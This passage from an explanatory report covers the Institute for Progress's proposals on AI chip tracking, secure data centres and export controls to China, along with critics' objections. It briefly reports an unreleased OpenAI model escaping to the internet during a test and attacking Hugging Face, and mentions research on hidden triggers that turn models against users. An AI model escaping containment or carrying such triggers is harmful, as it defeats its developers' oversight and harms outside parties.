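Chipmakers have also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

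Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection. The company developed location-tracking software after opposing a government requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips to rent them out, to use this software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

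So tracking is feasible, but 100,000 chips is only about 2 per cent of what IFP assumed Nvidia would produce in 2026 alone. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. A smuggler could also avoid it by posing as some other kind of buyer, a gap that a law could close by covering every buyer.

### Power for five-gigawatt clusters

IFP's plan for data centres comes from *Compute in America*, a three-part series that ran from June 2024 to February 2025. Brian Potter explained how AI data centres work, and Fist and Datta wrote the two parts on policy. They wanted American companies to build 5-gigawatt clusters within five years. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can train one model, and 5 gigawatts is the output of several nuclear power plants. The largest clusters at the time were about a fiftieth of that size.

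Fist and Datta identified power as the main bottleneck, though electricity is a small part of the cost. They put the cost of building a data centre at $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Each chip's electricity costs about $550 a year. Leaving a chip idle for one month wastes about $940 of investment, more than its electricity costs in a year, so companies have more reason to pay extra for power than to wait for it.

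They may have to wait a long time, because a new transmission line takes ten years on average. A gas plant can take as little as three, but the largest turbine maker, GE Vernova, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Geothermal power might grow quickly by using the oil industry's workers and drilling rigs. Fist and Datta calculated that 5 gigawatts would need 500 groups of three wells, with each group producing 10 megawatts. American drillers sink far more than 1,500 oil and gas wells in five years, but nobody had yet shown that advanced geothermal plants work at this scale.

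### Special Compute Zones

Fist and Datta proposed the Special Compute Zone for computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would look for sites on federal land, at retiring coal plants and near existing nuclear plants, and one official would coordinate the agencies. Their plan has two main legal tools.

The Defense Production Act lets the president intervene in industry for national defence. He could order manufacturers to deliver turbines and transformers to data centres before other customers, and offer loans for new power plants with security requirements attached. The law also lets the government make such loans without regard to other legal limits, and Fist and Datta thought this might allow the government to waive environmental reviews or override local zoning.

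The other, narrower tool is an exemption from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects that they fund or allow on federal land. Agencies can exempt kinds of work that do little harm, and the Institute for Progress wanted exemptions for design, site studies and the purchase of materials. Developers could then draw on federal loans earlier. Without the exemptions, a developer of a small nuclear reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the first loan payment arrives.

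Environmental groups and local residents have good reason to object to the broader powers. A 5-gigawatt cluster that ran on efficient gas plants all year would emit about 17.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That is about as much as 3.8 million American cars emit in a year. People nearby may also worry about air pollution, noise, water, property values and their electricity bills. Fist and Datta suggest classifying some environmental documents, and see it as an advantage that opponents would find it harder to sue.

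Fist and Datta reply that the National Environmental Policy Act only sets a procedure, and that an exempt project must still obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. This is a fair answer for site studies and materials, but not for a plan that would also override zoning and use the national-security exemption in the Endangered Species Act. The legal case for the exemption is also uncertain, because they acknowledge that projects under the Defense Production Act have always gone through environmental review and that federal regulations require it.

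Some people worried about AI risk have a different objection, that a faster build-out speeds up AI itself.

### Why companies would underinvest in security

The security half of the trade is mostly about protecting model weights. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and power, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that someone can copy. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta gives away, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A thief who copied a secret model of that size could run it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

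IFP sees a market failure in the security of AI model weights. A company whose weights are stolen loses part of its lead over competitors, but the public may lose more, since a hostile state could use the model for hacking or weapons design. The company has little reason to consider that wider loss, and if it slows down to build defences against state hackers, a less careful competitor may overtake it. IFP cites Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, who concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that defence against the most capable attackers would need far more investment than companies were on course to make.

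Fist and Datta would require companies in the zones to meet existing federal standards, including the Defense Department's strictest certification for contractors. They regard these standards as a baseline and propose that the government help companies exceed them. Agencies such as the FBI would screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data. A government team would regularly attack the data centres with the most sophisticated known methods to find weaknesses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would look for gaps in the standards for secure hardware, and national laboratories would research better protection. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist's shorter version of the plan, also proposes that the government track and guard shipments to the sites.

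The trade looks large enough to interest companies. By Fist and Datta's figures, a company with 100,000 H100s idle for a year would waste more than $1.1 billion, enough to pay for a lot of security.

A harder problem is that model weights don't stay only where a company trains them. Fist and Datta expect the data centres that serve users to be closer to customers, and each needs a copy of the weights. Guarding a training site in Nevada would do little good if a thief could take the same weights from an ordinary data centre elsewhere. The security requirements would have to apply to every site that runs the model, including those that never needed a fast permit.

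### Fast permits without the security

Fist and Datta found three problems with the order on AI infrastructure that President Biden signed in January 2025. It had no full plan to speed up permits, it insisted on clean energy, and its security requirements were too weak. They asked the Trump administration for a new order that would fix all three.

President Trump signed an executive order on data centres on 23 July 2025. It offered faster environmental reviews, federal land and financial support to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and it covered gas and coal plants as well as nuclear and geothermal ones. It dealt with the first two gaps much as IFP had asked. But it also revoked Biden's order, including the security requirements that IFP had wanted to strengthen, and did not require data centres to protect against state hackers to get a fast permit. The White House's AI Action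 Plan, published the same day, called for cooperation with AI companies against hackers and insiders, but did not make it a condition for permits.

The government had therefore given away much of what IFP wanted it to trade. By November 2026 a Malaysian data centre needed a licence to receive advanced American chips, while the July 2025 order set no comparable condition for American data centres seeking fast permits. The government can still bargain over individual sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and as landlord it can write security terms into the leases.

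## How does IFP connect national security with AI safety, and what do critics say?

IFP wants traceable chips and guarded data centres mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. But its staff also worry that AI could do serious harm whoever builds it, either through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) addresses both concerns. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. IFP proposes, among other measures, that the United States extend its lead over China to gain more time to manage the risks.

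### How a lead over China could make AI safer

IFP's argument starts from the claim that advanced AI will soon matter to military power, which IFP asserts more than it argues for. Its *Preparing for Launch* (2025) predicts that AI will reshape the foundations of national power within a decade if current trends continue. The claim is best supported for hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models, and Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. They expected Chinese organisations to have a model comparable to Mythos by the end of 2026.

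IFP is more explicit that compute largely decides who leads. In his April 2025 testimony for IFP, Fist called export controls the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to China matching American AI. Compute is also a practical target because a government can restrict chips more durably than algorithms or data. But IFP's own figures show that other factors matter too. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months, and they cite an industry estimate that the United States could gain another seven months by stopping distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones.

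IFP also claims that export controls preserve the US lead. Preserving that lead was US policy before IFP took it up. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces the aim of "as large of a lead as possible" to a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In an estimate for IFP, Fist and colleagues say the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools could raise this to well over a hundred times.

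They also think the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may fall at least tenfold each year. If so, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model within about a year, and a country with a hundredth could do it within about two. In their best case, the American lead grows to more than two years. The lead is now eight months and stopping distillation would add seven, so tighter controls would have to add more than nine. That is optimistic but roughly consistent with gaining a year for each tenfold advantage in compute. Each further year would require another tenfold advantage, so the strategy would soon reach its limit.

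IFP's most important safety claim is that a lead in AI gives the United States the time and means to make AI safe. In August 2025, IFP wrote that controls would be a poor use of effort unless the country used the lead to steer AI in a better direction. A year later, Fist and colleagues wrote that with a longer lead, American companies could move compute from automating research to making models safer, or to wider commercial use, and the government would have more leverage in negotiations. Some of IFP's funders see the controls in the same way. Writing about Open Philanthropy's AI grants in *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog lists the chip controls among the most concrete progress so far on worst-case AI risks.

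Finally, IFP argues that secure hardware serves both goals, because a well-guarded data centre keeps thieves out and can also stop a model from escaping. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently reached the internet during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fist and colleagues want the government to build a highly secure data centre where companies could test such models with less risk of escape. They cite a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small one. Location checks on chips would likewise make smuggling harder and could help inspectors count chips under a future agreement with China. The two goals conflict in one respect, because equipment that lets outsiders verify what a data centre is doing may give spies, or the models themselves, new ways to attack it. IFP therefore proposes separate buildings for the two purposes.

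### What IFP would do with the time

IFP mainly proposes building defences before attackers can use the same technology. AI that finds software flaws helps defenders if they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Biology is harder, since a terrorist might release an engineered virus faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine, so IFP also wants to restrict access in that field. For example, it wants companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request.

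*Preparing for Launch* introduces IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of project proposals. The first set had 16 essays, according to *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025). One contributor was Sella Nevo, whose RAND work on stolen model weights IFP also cites. In one project, "The Great Refactor", AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of widely used code into Rust, a programming language that rules out some common security flaws. Another project would look for hidden triggers that make a model act against its user. In January 2026, IFP opened a rolling call for more ideas, with $10,000 for each proposal it publishes.

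This emphasis separates IFP from many AI safety advocates. IFP agrees with critics that some of the advocates' proposals, such as requiring a licence for every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, are brittle and top-down. It expects dangerous capabilities to spread anyway and thinks many safety proposals ignore the harm of delaying new medicines. But it also complains that only about 2 per cent of AI papers deal with safety.

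Fist also told Congress in 2025 that defence money could fund research into how models arrive at their outputs, because the armed forces need reliable systems too. He wanted a government team to assess foreign models and their security implications, and suggested that the AI Safety Institute could house it. This would have given part of the institute a national security task without changing its whole mission. The government has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fist and colleagues now want it to have at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside AI companies.

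By August 2026 IFP had also accepted that the government might need to slow some AI research. The government would first set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research, then give any company that crossed one incentives to move people and compute to safety work or ordinary products. This is milder than a licensing regime, though officials would still have to decide where the thresholds lie.

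### Allies with different aims

Many supporters of chip controls don't share this reasoning. IFP wrote a 2025 playbook on industrial policy with two conservative groups, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation. The playbook includes Burga's conditional export controls and Fist's Special Compute Zones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, supported the Chip Security Act. MacKenzie reports in *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA* that American Compass also joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, in backing a bill to make chip companies fill American orders before Chinese ones.

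IFP supplies this alliance with numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, used its B30A figures to argue against selling that chip. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, whereas chip sales could cut the American lead from 30-fold to 1.7-fold. Those two ratios closely match IFP's B30A estimates.

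The allies can back the same bill without agreeing on what the lead is for. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the goal of the controls had been very unclear. She said politicians agreed that China was bad and could support anything that would hurt it.

National security professionals may be more worried about AI itself than this suggests. With support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed a group that included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, reports that most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership.

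### The race with China

Critics of this alliance rarely name IFP or Fist, even on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people worried about AI risk debate such policies. Most of what follows is therefore criticism of chip controls or of other groups that support them.

Some critics say the controls make an arms race more likely. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who fear advanced AI. It cites the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which it credits with shaping the October 2022 controls. Some people who worry about AI risk similarly regard the controls as a hostile act that makes China less willing to cooperate on safety.

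The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to the language of winning. *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025) says that a government set on winning the race should at least try to win it. In a comment on the post, Ngo called this line an example of a common mistake among AI safety people. IFP is open to the same charge, since *Preparing for Launch* says there is "no realistic plan B" if the United States loses its lead.

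The best reply is that rivals can still make agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with nuclear limits while competing in almost every other area. Fist and colleagues want the government to use its AI dialogue with China, planned for September 2026, to write shared guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments planned these talks despite almost four years of chip controls. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that Washington also announced its November rule shortly before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping.

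This shows that talks are possible, but an agreement on compute would be harder. Each side would need to know roughly how many chips the other has, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide chips they obtained illegally. Beijing might also suspect that Washington would use an honest count to enforce its export controls. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres, which would help with the count but wouldn't reduce the mistrust. An agreement would probably have to include an amnesty for smuggled chips or relax the controls somewhat in return for disclosure.

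### Spending the lead on speed

A lead over China makes AI safer only if someone uses that lead for safety, and American companies might instead keep developing AI as fast as they can. Fist and colleagues themselves note that leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers, and that competition may discourage them from investing in better control of their models.

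Much of that competition is between American companies. An eight-month lead over China doesn't let OpenAI slow down if Anthropic or Google is only weeks behind, and export controls don't change this. IFP would have to answer that Washington can set rules for all the American companies at once but not for Chinese ones, so a lead makes such rules easier to impose. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on rules that don't exist yet. IFP's 2026 recommendations include transparency laws and risk-management guidelines, but none would require a company to move compute to safety work.

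IFP's support for a faster American build-out makes this problem worse. Fist and colleagues want more power plants, transmission lines and data centres, and cite a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030. If more compute brings dangerous capabilities sooner, safety researchers will have less time to prepare. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* raises a different objection, that treating AI as a national priority leads to industrial policy that ultimately weakens national security.

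IFP replies that the country also needs compute for defence, and that blocking data centres would leave less compute for fixing software or researching safety. This argument is strongest for compute that companies actually use for those purposes, and much weaker for a 5-gigawatt cluster built to train the next model, unless the security and safety conditions come with it.

People who want slower AI can find a reason to favour chip sales in IFP's own figures. If memory supply is fixed, each new H200 made for China deprives American customers of up to 1.7 times as much compute as China gains. Sales would therefore reduce the world's total compute and slow the leading companies most. The counterargument is that US law applies to chips in American data centres, so the US government could limit dangerous research much more easily if most of the compute were at home. For people who want slower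 AI, the case for restricting chip sales therefore depends on how likely the government is to use that power.

### Donors and motives

Industry figures and officials have accused supporters of AI restrictions of using national security as a pretext for slowing AI down. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide campaign of fear about AI, and called the funding "propaganda money", according to Fortune (2025). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in so many ways that the poll is weak evidence of donors' influence.

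Nvidia made a similar accusation while fighting the bill to put American buyers first. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* reports that the company portrayed the Republican-proposed measure as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers". Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion in the next year from selling AI chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson also complained about "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply". The remark might describe IFP, but also several other think tanks. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is about the Horizon Institute, which also received money from Open Philanthropy.

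IFP has close ties to Open Philanthropy, which has funded it from the start and now employs its co-founder Caleb Watney. Fist has also mentored in a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Timothy Fist*. But the 2021 grant came more than three years before IFP's first report on chip sales, and its stated subjects included immigration and scientific research. Open Philanthropy could also openly fund work specifically on chip controls, as it did when IST (2025) started a project on the subject. The funding shows that IFP and its donor share concerns and people, but not that the donor chose IFP's conclusions.

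The accusation that IFP secretly wants to stop AI doesn't fit its policies very well either, since it has asked for 5-gigawatt clusters and fewer environmental reviews. IFP did say in 2026 that the government should prepare to slow some kinds of research, but it said so publicly. A fairer criticism is that its reports on individual chips concentrate on competition with China, so a congressional aide who read only those might not realise how much its staff worry about AI itself.

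Nvidia's critics, in turn, suspect the company of trying to stifle speech in favor of export controls. *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speach* describes widespread fear among think-tank researchers that the company will retaliate against them, though Adler found no "smoking gun". Whether the estimates are right doesn't depend on either side's motives.

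### Controls without superintelligence

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) raised a different objection, that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, is near. If it were only a few years off, delaying China that long might give the United States a permanent advantage. But Brookings thought that progress had plateaued and that leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. If so, controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies.

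Progress in 2026 has undercut the idea that AI will plateau. With Mythos, AI's hacking ability rose sharply within months. Fist and colleagues also describe an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time. By December, Rhodium Group considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, central to the debate over export controls. By Brookings' own logic, this is a reason to tighten them. Brookings also leaves out models that fall far short of superintelligence but still matter to national security, such as one that can break into power grids.

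The costs Brookings describes are still real, and Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, cites similar ones to argue for targeted enforcement instead of sweeping new restrictions. Mueller wrote *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* after Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive following 11 days of scandal. He argues that compute controls can work only if they cover more and more of the digital economy. The November rule on renting chips is an example.

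Brookings also doubts that the controls work, because Chinese companies have built good models anyway. It says one of these models, Zhipu's GLM-5, relied entirely on Chinese chips. But the White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model as of August 2026, on Nvidia's GB300 chips in rented data centres in Thailand. If that is true, Kimi K3 is stronger evidence of a large gap in the controls than of China no longer needing American chips.
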